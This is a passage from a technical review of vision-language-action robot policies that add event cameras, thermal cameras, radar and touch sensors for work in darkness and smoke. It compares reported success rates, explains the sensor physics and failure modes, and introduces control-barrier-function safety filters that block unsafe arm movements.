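| Enhanced by EvLight | 100% | 95% | 95% | 75% | 45% | 10% |
| Image plus E2VID picture | 80% | 60% | 55% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
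| Event overlay | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 60% |
| Event adapter | 100% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Because a grasp earned half credit, the image-only policy's 0% at 20 lux means that it never picked up the object. The adapter's 90% is good evidence that events can show where an object is, because its position varied and the frames were almost entirely black.

Zhai and colleagues brightened the colour image with RetinexNet and Retinexformer, using the networks' published weights. This helped a good deal at 30 lux, where the image still contained traces of the object, but hardly at all at 20 lux. RawVLA, which learned to process dark images for a particular policy, suggests that a restoration network trained for this camera might have done better.

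Adding events did not always solve the problem either. EvLight, which uses events to help enhance the colour image, scored 10% at 20 lux. E2VID reconstructs a picture from events alone, and the policy receives this picture as a second view. E2VID normally builds up the picture over time from a steady stream of events, but the arm produced them in bursts. Making a fresh picture each time the policy needed one raised the average from 36% to 53%, but the score at 20 lux was still only 10%.

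With the larger π0.5 in place of the original small VLA, the score from images alone was still 0% at 20 lux, compared with 90% with the adapter. Artificially darkening and blurring most of the training images raised the image-only average from 48% to 52%, but the score at 20 lux stayed at 0%.

### Training only in good light

Collecting demonstrations in the dark is inconvenient, so Zhai and colleagues also trained policies only on demonstrations recorded at 200 lux. The image-only policy scored 65% at 75 lux, 30% at 40 lux, and 0% at 30 and 20 lux. The adapter scored 85%, 75%, 70% and 45% at the same light levels.

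The overlay was much less reliable under these conditions. It scored 95% at 75 lux but only 10% at 30 and 20 lux. The policy had trained on coloured marks over a visible scene, and in the dark it received the same marks on a black background. The overlay's 60% score at 20 lux therefore seems to depend on the dim-light demonstrations, though none was as dark as the test.

### Darker still, and blurred

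Below 20 lux, the image-only methods scored close to zero. The adapter scored 95% at 15 lux, 85% at 10 and 80% at 4, but fell to 35% at 2 lux, where sensor noise began to mask the real events. The overlay fell from 65% at 15 lux to 30% at 2 lux.

Events also helped when long exposures blurred the colour frames. At an exposure of 300 ms, the score for putting an object into the cup rose from 40% with images alone to 90% with the overlay and 85% with the adapter. At 1,000 ms, it rose from 0% with images alone to 20% with the overlay and 25% with the adapter. The policy still received the blurred frame with the events, which may have limited the improvement.

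### Colour and occlusion

The sorting and stacking results showed that events leave out some information these tasks need. At 20 lux, the adapter scored 70% at sorting and 40% at stacking, while the image-only policy scored 0% at both.

In the sorting task, the arm usually still grasped the objects but often put them into the wrong cup. Events record changes in brightness, not colour. Once gripped, an object moves with the wrist camera, so it stays in the same place in the view and triggers few further events. A robot in a dark storeroom might therefore pick up a container correctly but put it on the wrong shelf, which could be dangerous if the contents are hazardous.

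In the stacking task, the cube in the gripper blocked the wrist camera's view of the cube below, and the arm had no other view. Like an ordinary camera, an event camera cannot see through objects, and the adapter scored only 60% even at 75 lux, the same as the image-only policy.

### Event-VLA adds events after the language model

E-VLA's adapter changes the image features before the language model receives them. This could disturb the links between words and images that the model learned in pretraining. *Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the events out of the language model and adds them to its output.

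The system converts the last 40 ms of events into a three-channel image. One channel emphasises changes within the last few milliseconds, another emphasises activity that stands out from its surroundings, and the third counts the events at each pixel. A separate encoder turns this image into event tokens.

Meanwhile the language model processes the colour images, the instruction, the arm's posture and a set of placeholder tokens for the coming movements. Each of its output tokens then retrieves relevant information from the event tokens, an operation called cross-attention. A learned gate controls how much of it to add:

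*Z*′ = Norm(*Z* + Γ ⊙ *E*).

Here *Z* is the output tokens, *E* is the information they retrieved from the events, and Γ is the gate's values, which lie between 0 and 1. ⊙ multiplies each value separately, and Norm rescales the result. If the event information would raise a value by 0.5 and the gate is at 0.2, the system adds 0.1. The action head computes the movements from the adjusted tokens.

In good light, the trained policy succeeded in 96.5% of simulated trials with event input and 96.2% with that input switched off, so it could still work from colour images.

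### Simulated darkness in LIBERO-Cross

Liu and colleagues created LIBERO-Cross to test the policy in the dark. It darkens the images of the standard LIBERO tasks and adds noise and slight blur. The table gives average success rates over 2,000 trials per policy and level. The signal-to-noise ratio is for a single pixel on a mid-grey surface.

| Level | Light left | Signal-to-noise ratio | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | MM-ACT | Event-VLA |
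|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All | – | 94.2% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Mild | 1/5 | 6 | 91.7% | 93.9% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Dark | 1/9 | 1 | 89.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Severe | 1/27 | 0.25 | 61.9% | 61.2% | 69.6% | 95.6% |

At the severe level, Event-VLA beat the RGB-only policies by at least 26 points. Without event input, its success rate fell to 60.6%, so the gain came from the events rather than from a better policy overall.

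Where the event data entered the model made little difference to success. Of the two alternatives to Event-VLA's design, feeding event tokens directly into the language model gave 95.1% success, and merging them with the image features through an adapter gave 94.2%. Speed is a better argument for Event-VLA's design, which added about 2 ms to each prediction, whereas processing the event tokens in the language model added 63 ms.

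### Event-VLA on a real arm

The real-world test used a Franka arm with two ordinary cameras and a DAVIS event camera. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks, under different lighting conditions. The robot had to put tape in a box, put a tennis ball in a box, put milk on a plate and ring a bell. Each policy made 40 attempts per lighting condition.

| Policy | Normal light | Low light | Near-dark |
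|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 75% | 55% | 15% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Event-VLA | 72.5% | 70% | 52.5% |

Event data more than tripled the success rate in near-darkness, but Event-VLA's success rate was still 20 points lower than in normal light. In simulation, the drop was less than one point. Liu and colleagues do not give the light levels in lux, so it is hard to compare their near-dark room with the 20 lux of the E-VLA tests.

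In one reported failure, the target had weak contrast and moved little relative to the camera, so it triggered too few events. The policy misjudged the target's position, and the arm failed to complete the task. Perceptual failures can therefore lead to spatial failures with event cameras too, especially when an object barely stands out from the table.

### Why RGB-only policies do better in simulated darkness

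RGB-only policies still succeeded in over 60% of trials at the severe level of LIBERO-Cross, but scored zero on E-VLA's real arm at 20 lux. The two tests differ in other ways besides simulation versus a real robot. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested their ECHO policy both in simulation, on RLBench tasks, and on a real Astribot robot, with 20 attempts per task. ECHO combines events from a wrist camera with a record of where the gripper has been and a prediction of upcoming events.

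| Test | Darkness | RGB-only policy, good light to dark | Policy with events, good light to dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Cross, simulated | 1/27 of the light | π0: 94% to 62% | Event-VLA: 97% to 96% |
| RLBench, simulated | 1/16 of the light | π0: 49% to 39% | ECHO: 69% to 53% |
| Astribot, pick and place | Below 10 lux | π0: 80% to 55% | ECHO: 90% to 80% |
| Franka, four tasks | Near-dark | π0: 75% to 15% | Event-VLA: 73% to 53% |
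| SO100, pick and place | 20 lux | Small VLA: 100% to 0% | E-VLA adapter: 100% to 90% |

The Astribot result shows that an RGB-only policy can sometimes succeed in a real dark room. The Astribot's colour camera may have been more sensitive than the SO100 arm's, and a quarter of the policy's demonstrations took place in the same severe darkness as the test. Simply adding events to π0 raised success there only from 55% to 60%, a difference of one attempt. The benefit of an event camera therefore depends on how much the colour camera can still record and on how the policy uses the events.

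The strength of the degradation probably explains much of the gap. At the severe level of LIBERO-Cross, noise is about four times as strong as the signal in a single mid-grey pixel. But a vision encoder combines many pixels. Averaging a 16-by-16 patch would reduce independent noise by a factor of 16, raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.25 to about 4, so a bottle that fills several patches could still be detectable. On the SO100 arm, the pixels were clipped to black, so averaging could not help.

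Success on the LIBERO tasks was near zero when every camera view was black, which supports this explanation because those tests were also simulated. The severe level of LIBERO-Cross is better described as very dim and noisy than as completely dark.

Memorised layouts probably also help the simulated policies. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) replaced the learned policy with a search through the demonstrations. At each step, the program finds the recorded moments most like the current one and carries out a weighted average of the movements that followed. It succeeded in 91.7% of LIBERO trials, and in 57.2% when it compared images of only 16 by 16 pixels. A very coarse view can therefore be enough to pick a suitable movement when the layout is familiar.

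LIBERO-Cross keeps these layouts and changes only the images. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that models that replay training movements can still score highly on tests with unchanged layouts. The SO100 arm had to find objects placed across the whole workspace, so a learned spatial prior was much less useful.

Still, memorised layouts cannot be the whole explanation. With the tiny images, the search program failed every trial in LIBERO-Object, a group of tasks in which several small objects share one scene. The RGB-only policies had success rates of 75% to 77% on these tasks in severe darkness, so they must have been getting more from the dark images than the program got from 16 by 16 pictures. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) also found that its memory-based policy's success rate on LIBERO was 13 to 43 points higher when the policy responded to new observations than when it only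 replayed movements.

### Were the simulated events too clean?

Event-VLA achieved its 95.6% with simulated events, and their source affects how much credit the method should get. LIBERO has no event camera, so Liu and colleagues trained a network on normal, well-lit LIBERO videos to predict event images from ordinary video frames.

The paper doesn't state whether the network received the original frames or the darkened ones during the tests, but its description suggests the original frames. The paper applies the degradation to the colour images and treats the events as coming from an additional sensor that observes the same movements. Event-VLA's nearly constant success rate also fits this reading, because noise in the severely degraded frames would probably have disturbed the network's predictions.

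If the events did come from clean frames, Event-VLA received an almost clean signal of the scene's edges at every light level. A real event camera would have missed weak edges and added false events in the dark. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may not fully capture the noise and triggering of a real sensor. Using clean frames would make the advantage of adding an event camera look larger than it is, but it would not explain why RGB-only policies keep 60%, because they never receive the events. The 52.5% on the real arm is the better guide to what Event-VLA can do in near-darkness.

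### Collisions in the dark remain unmeasured

Neither E-VLA nor Event-VLA was designed to study collisions. Zhai and colleagues score grasps and placements, and Liu and colleagues count completed tasks. Their appendices report more light levels, design comparisons and results for individual tasks, but not contact forces, collision counts or distances from obstacles. *Is Success All You Need* (2026) examines how robots move in successful trials under disturbed inputs. A similar analysis of the trials in the dark would show whether the arm touched other objects during the task.

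In near-darkness, Event-VLA failed 19 of 40 attempts, compared with 34 for π0, but this does not prove that it was safer, because its failures may have led to more collisions. If π0 often stayed still when it could see nothing, it might have hit something in only 10% of its failures. If Event-VLA moved towards misjudged targets, it might have hit something in 30% of its own. We would then expect 3.4 failures with a collision for π0 and 5.7 for Event-VLA. These percentages are invented, but the published results do not rule them out.

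## Thermal cameras, radar and touch

Thermal cameras, radar and touch sensors do not need light. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects emit, a radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, and a touch sensor responds when something presses against it. Unlike an event camera, a thermal camera or radar can detect a stationary object while the robot is still. But each sensor can mislead a policy in its own way, and most experiments with them on robot arms took place in good light.

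### What a thermal camera measures

Every object emits infrared radiation, and it emits more as it gets warmer. Near room temperature, the emission is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, roughly 20 times that of visible light. Thermal cameras record this long-wave infrared (LWIR), usually between 8 and 14 micrometres. A warm cup on a cool table therefore looks the same in a thermal image whether the room is lit or dark.

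The camera measures radiation, though, and not temperature itself. A real surface emits only a share of the maximum possible at its temperature. This share is its emissivity, ε. An opaque surface reflects the rest from its surroundings, so the camera receives

*R* = ε · *B*(*T*) + (1 − ε) · *B*(*T*ₛ).

Here *B*(*T*) is the maximum radiation an object at temperature *T* can emit, and *T*ₛ is the temperature of the surroundings. Skin, wood, paper and most paints have an emissivity of about 0.9 or more, but polished metal can have an emissivity of 0.1 or less. Since *B* grows roughly with the fourth power of absolute temperature, a polished steel pot with an emissivity of 0.1, at 80 °C in a room at 20 °C, looks like a matt object at about 28 °C. A robot that relies on the thermal image could hand someone a pot hot enough to burn them.

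Polished metal also reflects LWIR like a mirror, so a person's reflection in a steel worktop can look like a warm object below the surface. Ordinary glass blocks LWIR, so a thermal camera pointed at a window records the temperature of the pane and some faint reflections, but nothing behind it. A household mirror looks much the same, because its metal coating lies behind glass.

Heat can also remain after an object is gone. A hot cup warms the table under it, and the warm patch may stay visible for a minute or more after someone removes the cup. A policy that has learned to reach for warm things could reach for the patch.

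### Thermal crossover

When a target and its background reach the same temperature, the contrast between them vanishes. Outdoors, this thermal crossover often happens in the morning and evening, because the sun warms different materials at different rates. Indoors, it happens to anything that stands in a room for long enough. If the cup, the table and the surroundings are all at temperature *T*, the formula becomes

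ε · *B*(*T*) + (1 − ε) · *B*(*T*) = *B*(*T*),

whatever the emissivity. A steel cup and a wooden table then send exactly the same radiation to the camera.

A thermal camera alone is a poor choice for a dark storeroom full of objects at room temperature. Suppose a cup of tea starts at 60 °C in a room at 20 °C, and the difference shrinks to 37% of its previous value every 40 minutes. The cup is 2 °C warmer than the room after two hours and 0.1 °C warmer after four. Typical uncooled thermal cameras have a noise of about 0.05 °C, so by then the cup is barely visible to the camera.

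People are easier to detect because their bodies stay warm. But a hand with skin at 32 °C can blend into an equally warm machine housing, and a thick glove can keep its outer surface close to room temperature.

### LWIR in smoke and hot gas

Smoke weakens LWIR much less than visible light if its particles are much smaller than LWIR wavelengths. Many soot particles are smaller than a micrometre, and they absorb less at longer wavelengths. If smoke with a visible extinction coefficient of 1 per metre weakens LWIR a twentieth as strongly as visible light, 86% of an object's LWIR reaches a camera 3 m away, compared with 5% of its visible light. Larger droplets, such as those in steam or the spray from a fire hose, can block both almost equally.

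Hot smoke also emits LWIR, which has the same effect as airlight in a colour image. In the example, soot at 200 °C would add slightly more radiation than reaches the camera from a table at 20 °C. This added radiation changes as the smoke drifts. If the camera spreads its 256 brightness levels over the range from 20 to 200 °C, a cup that is 2 °C warmer than the table differs from it by only about three levels.

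These are estimates from simplified physics. None of the experiments described below on manipulation policies that use thermal cameras included smoke, so they do not show how well a robot arm could find objects in smoke.

### Turning temperature into colour

A pretrained vision encoder takes images with three colour channels, but a thermal camera records a single value per pixel. *ThermoAct* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each temperature a colour, from dark purple at 20 °C to yellowish white at 35 °C. The policy π0 then processes the coloured image with its ordinary image encoder.

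This pseudo-colour image needs no new network parts, but the temperature range matters. With 256 levels over 15 °C, each level covers about 0.06 °C, which preserves small differences. Anything above 35 °C presumably gets the same colour, so a cup at 40 °C and a hair straightener at 200 °C would look equally hot.

The researchers kept the colour camera on the wrist of a Kinova arm and replaced the external colour camera with a thermal one. A separate vision-language model divided long tasks into short steps, and π0 carried them out. In five steps that depended on temperature, such as picking up warm water or taking an overheated battery off a conveyor belt, the arm succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 42% for a version with two colour cameras. Each figure combines five sets of ten trials.

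Without the external colour camera, the arm often hovered above low objects and then needed several attempts or failed. Son and colleagues suggest that the policy had used the external colour view to judge height. Replacing a view that the policy needs with a thermal camera can therefore cause new spatial failures.

### Adding temperature to the colour image

*Thermo-VLA* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the colour image and adds thermal information to it. The system builds on π0.5 and uses a humanoid robot with a colour camera and a thermal camera on its head and a colour camera on each wrist. The software first estimates the background temperature from the upper edge of the thermal image. It then makes one image of only what is colder than the background and another of only what is hotter.

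An encoder turns the two images into tokens *K* (cold) and *H* (hot). A small network compares them with the instruction and chooses two weights, α and β, that add up to 1. The system adds the weighted tokens to the tokens *Z* of the head camera's colour image:

*Z*(cold) = *Z* + α*K* and *Z*(hot) = *Z* + β*H*.

For the instruction to pick up a cold bottle, α might be 0.9 and β 0.1. The language model receives both results, each of which still contains the original colour information. Engineers call this kind of addition a residual, and the weights are its gates.

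The background estimate could be too high in a burning building. Hot smoke collects under the ceiling, and if it fills the upper edge of the image, the software would use the smoke's temperature as the background. Everything else in the room, including a warm hand, could then appear in the cold image.

Chen and colleagues recorded 1,307 demonstrations and tested each instruction in 20 trials. Thermo-VLA's success rate averaged 86% over four tasks that depended on temperature. It always chose the cold bottle and always removed the cage with a simulated dead mouse, which gave off no heat. Its success rate was only 58% when it had to choose a coffee by its relative temperature and add sugar to it.

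A π0.5 policy that received the thermal image as an extra camera view averaged 68%, and ThermoAct averaged 38%. In the mouse task, the π0.5 policy sometimes picked the conspicuous warm target instead of the cold one. ThermoAct may have scored low partly because it was moved to a two-armed humanoid, where it tended to use one arm whichever side the target was on.

Thermal input also made the policies worse at ordinary visual tasks. The colour-only π0.5 succeeded 93% of the time at choosing a bottle by its position and 84% at choosing an object by what it was. Adding the thermal image as an extra view lowered these figures to 85% and 71%. Thermo-VLA did better than this, but still slightly worse than the colour-only policy. The researchers suggest that π0.5 benefits from its extensive training on colour images, which has no equivalent for thermal images.

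### Temperature tests are not darkness tests

Thermo-VLA was tested in ordinary light and in red light. Its average over three temperature tasks fell from 81% in ordinary light to 76% in red light, while the average for the π0.5 policy with an extra thermal view fell from 72% to 68%. Red light distorts colours, but a camera can still record edges, positions and the gripper, so these results provide little evidence of how either policy would perform if the camera recorded nothing.

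Most thermal manipulation studies, including *ThermoAct*, test only whether a robot can choose an object by its temperature. *Safe-Night VLA* also darkened the colour images. Without that change, a policy can use the thermal image to decide which bottle to take and the colour image to locate it, whereas in the dark it would have to use the thermal image for both.

One test by Chen and colleagues suggests that Thermo-VLA divides the work in this way. When they set the thermal residual to zero, the robot still reached, grasped and placed objects, but its success rate on the temperature tasks fell to about 50%, as if it were guessing between two objects. Its basic movements evidently did not need the thermal image. Whether the thermal image could guide those movements without a colour image remains untested.

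### How radar measures distance

Millimetre-wave radar uses radio waves between 1 and 10 mm long. According to Harlow and colleagues, commercial sensors mostly work at 76 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is just under 4 mm. Smoke particles are thousands of times smaller than this and barely disturb the waves, so the radar in the milliMap test could map a smoke-filled corridor.

The radar sends out a chirp, a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency is higher than that of the echo. If the frequency rises at a rate *S* and the object is at a distance *d*, the difference is

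*f* = 2*Sd*/*c*,

where *c* is the speed of light. For a chirp that rises by 4 GHz in 40 millionths of a second, an object 0.6 m away produces a difference of 400 kHz. The radar measures this frequency and calculates the distance from it. A change between successive echoes also shows how fast an object is approaching, which could help to detect a moving hand.

Radar measures direction less precisely, because it does so by comparing an echo's arrival at several antennas and a small chip has room for only a few. Harlow and colleagues give an angular resolution for typical chip radars of about 1° horizontally but between 2° and 20° vertically. At half a metre, 1° covers about 9 mm and 20° covers 18 cm, so a radar with 20° resolution can fail to separate a cup from the table under it and a hand above it. Distance resolution is about 4 cm at best, so two objects at nearly the same distance may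 also merge.

When a radar echo bounces off a wall or the ground on its way back, it travels farther and produces a ghost target behind the reflecting surface. Metal worktops and machine housings around a robot arm could cause many such echoes. Waves from different parts of the scene also interfere, which creates false points and cancels real ones.

Radar software removes much of this clutter by comparing each echo with its neighbours, but the comparison can also remove real objects. Harlow and colleagues show an example in which one common filter detects only one of two targets, while two others detect both. A hand reflects radar much more weakly than a metal pan, so a filter like the first could miss a hand beside a pan.

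### Sensor masks that need a colour image

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniVLA*, give radar, thermal and sound measurements to a small VLA. Their software first turns each measurement into an image. For radar, this is a heat map of how strongly each direction reflects. A vision-language model then reads the instruction and names the relevant objects, such as "cardboard boxes", and a segmentation network outlines them in the colour image. Inside the outlines, the software replaces the colour pixels with the sensor's heat map:

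*I*(masked) = *M* · *I*(sensor) + (1 − *M*) · *I*(colour).

The mask *M* is 1 inside an outline and 0 elsewhere. The result still looks much like an ordinary picture, so the pretrained encoder can process it without retraining.

In the radar task, the robot had to find and open the closed box that contained an object, which it could do only by chance with a colour camera alone. Across the thermal, radar and sound tasks, OmniVLA succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 56% for a policy that received the raw sensor images and 25% for one that received only colour images. OmniVLA needed half as much training data as the policy with raw sensor images to reach a similar success rate.

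In darkness or smoke, however, this method could discard data from the sensor that still works. If the segmentation network finds no box in a black colour image, *M* is 0 everywhere and the masked image is also black. The radar may have measured the box well, but none of its data reaches the policy. Guo and colleagues designed the masks for hidden properties of visible objects, and they work well for that purpose. A robot for dark rooms would need to make the masks from the thermal or radar data.

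Chen and colleagues describe MuseVLA, another VLA with several sensors, which selects sensors according to the instruction. This suits a request for a cold drink, where temperature matters. But an instruction to pick up a cup contains no information about whether the room is dark or smoky, so a robot would also have to choose its sensors by how well they currently work.

### Is radar precise enough for a grasp?

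A single radar reading is usually too coarse to aim a gripper, but an arm can produce a sharper image by moving the sensor. Deng, Xue and Chen (2025), in *FuseGrasp*, mounted a small radar on a Franka arm and swept it over a table. Software combined measurements from 161 by 84 positions as if they came from one large antenna. A neural network then used the radar image to correct a depth camera's measurements of transparent objects, such as glass bowls, which optical sensors often measure incorrectly.

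After calibration, the radar images had a median error of 0.5 cm for a plastic bowl and 1 cm for a glass one. The corrected depth was less accurate, with an average error of 4.1 cm across the transparent surfaces. That can be accurate enough for closing a wide gripper around a bottle, but not for inserting a plug.

The arm attempted to collect 12 transparent objects under each of four lighting conditions.

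| Light | Collected with cameras alone | Collected with cameras and radar |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sunlight | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Weak sunlight | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Indoor light | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| No light | 3 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Radar can thus help an arm grasp in the dark. But collecting 45 objects took 66 attempts, so 21 attempts, about a third, failed. Anyone using such a robot near glasses would need to know whether it knocked anything over during those failures.

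The sweep took about 30 seconds, during which a person could move a hand into the workspace. It also depended on very accurate arm movements. In a simulation, the median depth error for a cylinder was 2.8 cm when the arm's position was known to 0.1 mm and 7.9 cm when it was known to 1 mm. The software also subtracted an earlier radar image of the empty workspace, so a tray that someone had moved since then could leave false echoes.

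*FuseGrasp* did not include tests in smoke, and its results without the depth camera are discouraging. The average depth error was 16 cm with only colour and radar images, and 15 cm with only colour and depth images. The system needs all three kinds of image to be precise, and smoke would degrade the colour and depth images. Radar could still detect an obstacle in an arm's path, which requires less precision than grasping.

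### What touch can and cannot prevent

Many touch sensors for grippers contain a small camera that films a soft gel from inside. Pressing against an object deforms the gel and moves the markers on its surface. The camera has its own light and a closed housing, so darkness and smoke outside hardly affect it.

In a single touch image, the gel can look the same whether the gripper is closing on an object or letting go. To distinguish the two, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Touch from Motion*, multiply each point's displacement from its position before contact by its movement since the last frame. If a point has shifted 3 pixels to the right in total and 1 pixel to the right since the last frame, the product is +3 and contact is increasing. If the latest movement is instead 1 pixel to the left, the product is −3 and contact is decreasing.

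With this signal and a new way of combining touch and vision, their policy erased a whiteboard in 87% of 15 trials, compared with 47% for a camera-only policy. It inserted a light bulb in 40% of trials, compared with 13% for the camera-only policy. It also completed tasks under changing light. However, touch can help only after the gripper reaches the object, and the researchers note that the policy remains limited when the visual disturbance is extreme or the object's position changes.

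In the dark, a robot can miss its grasp on a cup and then move across the table as if it were holding the cup. A touch sensor can correct this dangerous error by showing that the closed gripper is empty.

But touch cannot prevent the first collision, because the sensor responds only after contact. Suppose the gripper moves at 20 cm/s and needs 0.1 seconds to stop after it touches something. It travels another

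0.2 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.02 m,

or 2 cm. If the arm and the object together resist with 10 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches 200 newtons, the limit above which *SafeVLA-Bench* flags a contact. At 2 cm/s, the gripper would travel only 2 mm and the force would be 20 newtons. An arm that feels its way in the dark therefore has to move slowly. It also has to react to touch in the middle of an action chunk, and it needs sensors wherever it might hit something, since a sensor in the fingertip cannot detect a blow from the elbow.

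### Training with touch and running without it

Touch sensors add cost and maintenance, so some researchers use them only during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TacitTouch. A teacher policy, SimpleTouch, is trained with cameras and touch sensors. A student policy based on π0.5 then learns to produce the same movements from camera images and joint measurements alone.

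Both policies use flow matching. At the same unfinished movement, the student predicts a velocity *v*ₛ and the teacher a velocity *v*ₜ. Training reduces

‖*v*ₛ − *v*ₜ‖² + 0.01*F* + *D*,

where *F* measures how much the internal features of the two policies differ and *D* is the usual error against the human demonstration. The features matter a good deal. Without *F*, average success in simulation fell from 77.5% to 65%.

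The real-world test used a Franka arm with a wrist camera and four tasks: sorting balls, inserting a USB plug, wiping a board and moving chips. Each policy made 20 attempts per task. The researchers then halved every pixel value in the camera images and repeated the test. TacImag, another method in the comparison, predicts touch signals from the images while the robot runs.

| Policy | Touch while running | Normal images | Brightness halved |
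|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 50% | 38.75% |
| TacImag | Predicted | 55% | 46.25% |
| TacitTouch | None | 72.5% | 66.25% |
| SimpleTouch | Measured | 76.25% | 73.75% |

TacitTouch was 27.5 points ahead of π0.5 with darker images and 22.5 points ahead with normal ones, so most of its advantage came from better handling of contact. With darker images, π0.5 succeeded nine fewer times out of 80, TacitTouch five fewer and SimpleTouch two fewer. This is consistent with the touch policies being more tolerant of dim images, but the differences are too small to establish it. In simulation, darkening the images did not change the average for either π0.5 or TacitTouch.

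Halving pixel values in software is also a mild test, because it adds no photon noise and the images still show every object clearly.

On other tasks, the student gained little or nothing from the teacher. In a simulated insertion task, measured touch raised success from 25% to 85%, but the student stayed at 25%. When classifying objects by grasping them, the teacher succeeded in 99% of trials, the student in 51% and the camera-only policy in 48%. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the images lacked the necessary information or the training failed to extract it. In complete darkness the information is certainly missing, because a student without touch sensors has neither images of the object nor any measurement of contact.

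### When working sensors disagree

Sensors can give conflicting readings even when none of them is faulty, because they measure different things. If a cup is behind a sheet of glass, the colour camera records the cup, the thermal camera records only the glass, and the radar may receive a strong echo from the glass. These readings are all accurate, since the cup is there and the glass blocks the way to it.

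If two sensors measure the position of the same object, the standard method is to weight each by its precision. For estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is

*x* = (*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose a thermal camera locates the cup 10 cm to the right of the table's centre, with an error of 2 cm. From a nearly black colour image, the policy estimates 10 cm to the left, mostly because the cup usually stands there. If the software correctly assigns the colour estimate an error of 10 cm, the combined estimate is 9.2 cm to the right, close enough to grasp the cup. If it treats the colour estimate as being as precise as the thermal one, the combined estimate is the centre of the table, 10 cm from each sensor's estimate.

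Averaging is unsafe in the second case because the estimates differ by 20 cm, while two estimates with errors of 2 cm should typically differ by about √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 cm. At least one of them is probably wrong, or they refer to different objects. A second look from another angle is then more useful than an average.

Training usually sets these weights implicitly in learned policies, and demonstrations in good light teach them to rely on the colour image. Chen and colleagues tested a conflict of this kind by swapping the temperatures of familiar objects, for example by using cold milk where the training data had hot milk. The π0.5 policy with an extra thermal view succeeded in only 10% of trials, far less than guessing between two objects would give. It apparently chose by appearance, although the thermal image showed which object was correct. Thermo-VLA succeeded in 60%, so its separate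 treatment of temperature reduced the problem but did not solve it.

How the network combines its inputs also affects performance. Xu and colleagues point out that joining the features of two sensors can let one dominate the other, while training a separate policy for each sensor and merging their movements prevents each policy from using the other sensor's information. Their design gives each sensor its own parameters but lets information pass between them. It averaged 80% on two tasks, compared with 70% when they joined the features directly. These tests used working sensors and do not show how the policy would respond if touch and vision contradicted each other.

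### When a sensor fails silently

Some failures are obvious, such as a disconnected camera that sends no data. In a silent failure, the sensor keeps sending data that look normal but are wrong or out of date. A thermal camera may repeat its last image, or a knock may shift a radar so that every position it reports is off by 5 cm.

In the test that set Thermo-VLA's thermal residual to zero, a person watching the robot would have seen a competent grasp and might have noticed the fault only because the robot chose the wrong bottle. If the task were to remove an overheated battery, the robot could pick up a cool one just as competently and leave the hazard in place.

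A frozen thermal image could be worse than a missing one, which may leave the policy guessing. The frozen image clearly shows a cup that someone has since moved, or an empty space where a hand now rests. Randomly leaving out a sensor during training, as E-VLA does with its colour images, prepares a policy for missing input but not for false input.

Simple checks can detect some of these faults. A working thermal camera's noise changes from frame to frame, so two identical images suggest that the picture has frozen. Many uncooled thermal cameras also freeze the picture briefly while they close an internal shutter to recalibrate, and the policy should not treat those frames as new. A misaligned sensor is harder to detect because its data keep changing normally. The robot can look for its own gripper in the thermal or radar image and compare its position there with the position calculated from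 the joint sensors. This check works in the dark if the gripper is warm enough, or reflects radar well enough, to stand out.

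## Safety filters that block unsafe movements

Every sensor can give misleading data in some conditions, and some faults look like normal data. A safety filter limits the resulting harm by checking each movement just before the arm carries it out. If the movement would bring the arm too close to an obstacle, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted movement. The check works the same way whether the policy's movement was based on a clear view or on its learned spatial prior in the dark. But the filter depends on obstacle positions, which many designs get from cameras.

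### The safe set and the permitted step

Let *h* be the distance between the arm and the nearest obstacle. The safe set contains every position of the arm for which *h* is zero or more. A control barrier function (CBF) is a function like *h* that also meets a second requirement: from every safe position, the robot has at least one movement that keeps it safe. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, write the condition on each step as

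*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · *h*(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With γ = 0.2, the arm may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance in one step.

In the "Touch the box" task, Yu and colleagues modelled a wall 5 cm behind the gripper's starting position. Suppose the policy keeps outputting large backward movements and γ is 0.2, so the filter lets the gripper cover at most 20% of the remaining distance in each step. The first step can be 1 cm, which leaves 4 cm, and the next four leave 3.2, 2.56, 2.05 and 1.64 cm. After *t* steps at least 5 × 0.8^*t* cm remain, so the gripper slows down but never reaches the wall. Control engineers call the set of positions on the safe side of the wall forward invariant, because a robot that starts inside it stays inside.

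A larger γ lets the arm approach faster. With γ = 1, it could touch the wall in a single step but not pass it.

### The program on the Franka arm

A real arm has seven joints, and any part of it can hit something. The filter therefore has to find joint movements that follow the policy's request as closely as the constraints allow. Yu and colleagues do this with a quadratic program, which minimises a squared error under linear limits. It extends the solver that turns the policy's requested change of pose *u* into joint displacements Δ*q*:

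minimise ‖*J*(*q*)Δ*q* − *u*‖² + λ‖Δ*q*‖²

subject to

∇*h*(*q*) · Δ*q* + γ*h*(*q*) ≥ 0,

*q*(min) ≤ *q* + Δ*q* ≤ *q*(max).

The two constraints are new, but the first line is the same as before. The Jacobian *J*(*q*) converts joint turns into gripper motion, and the damping term with λ discourages large turns.

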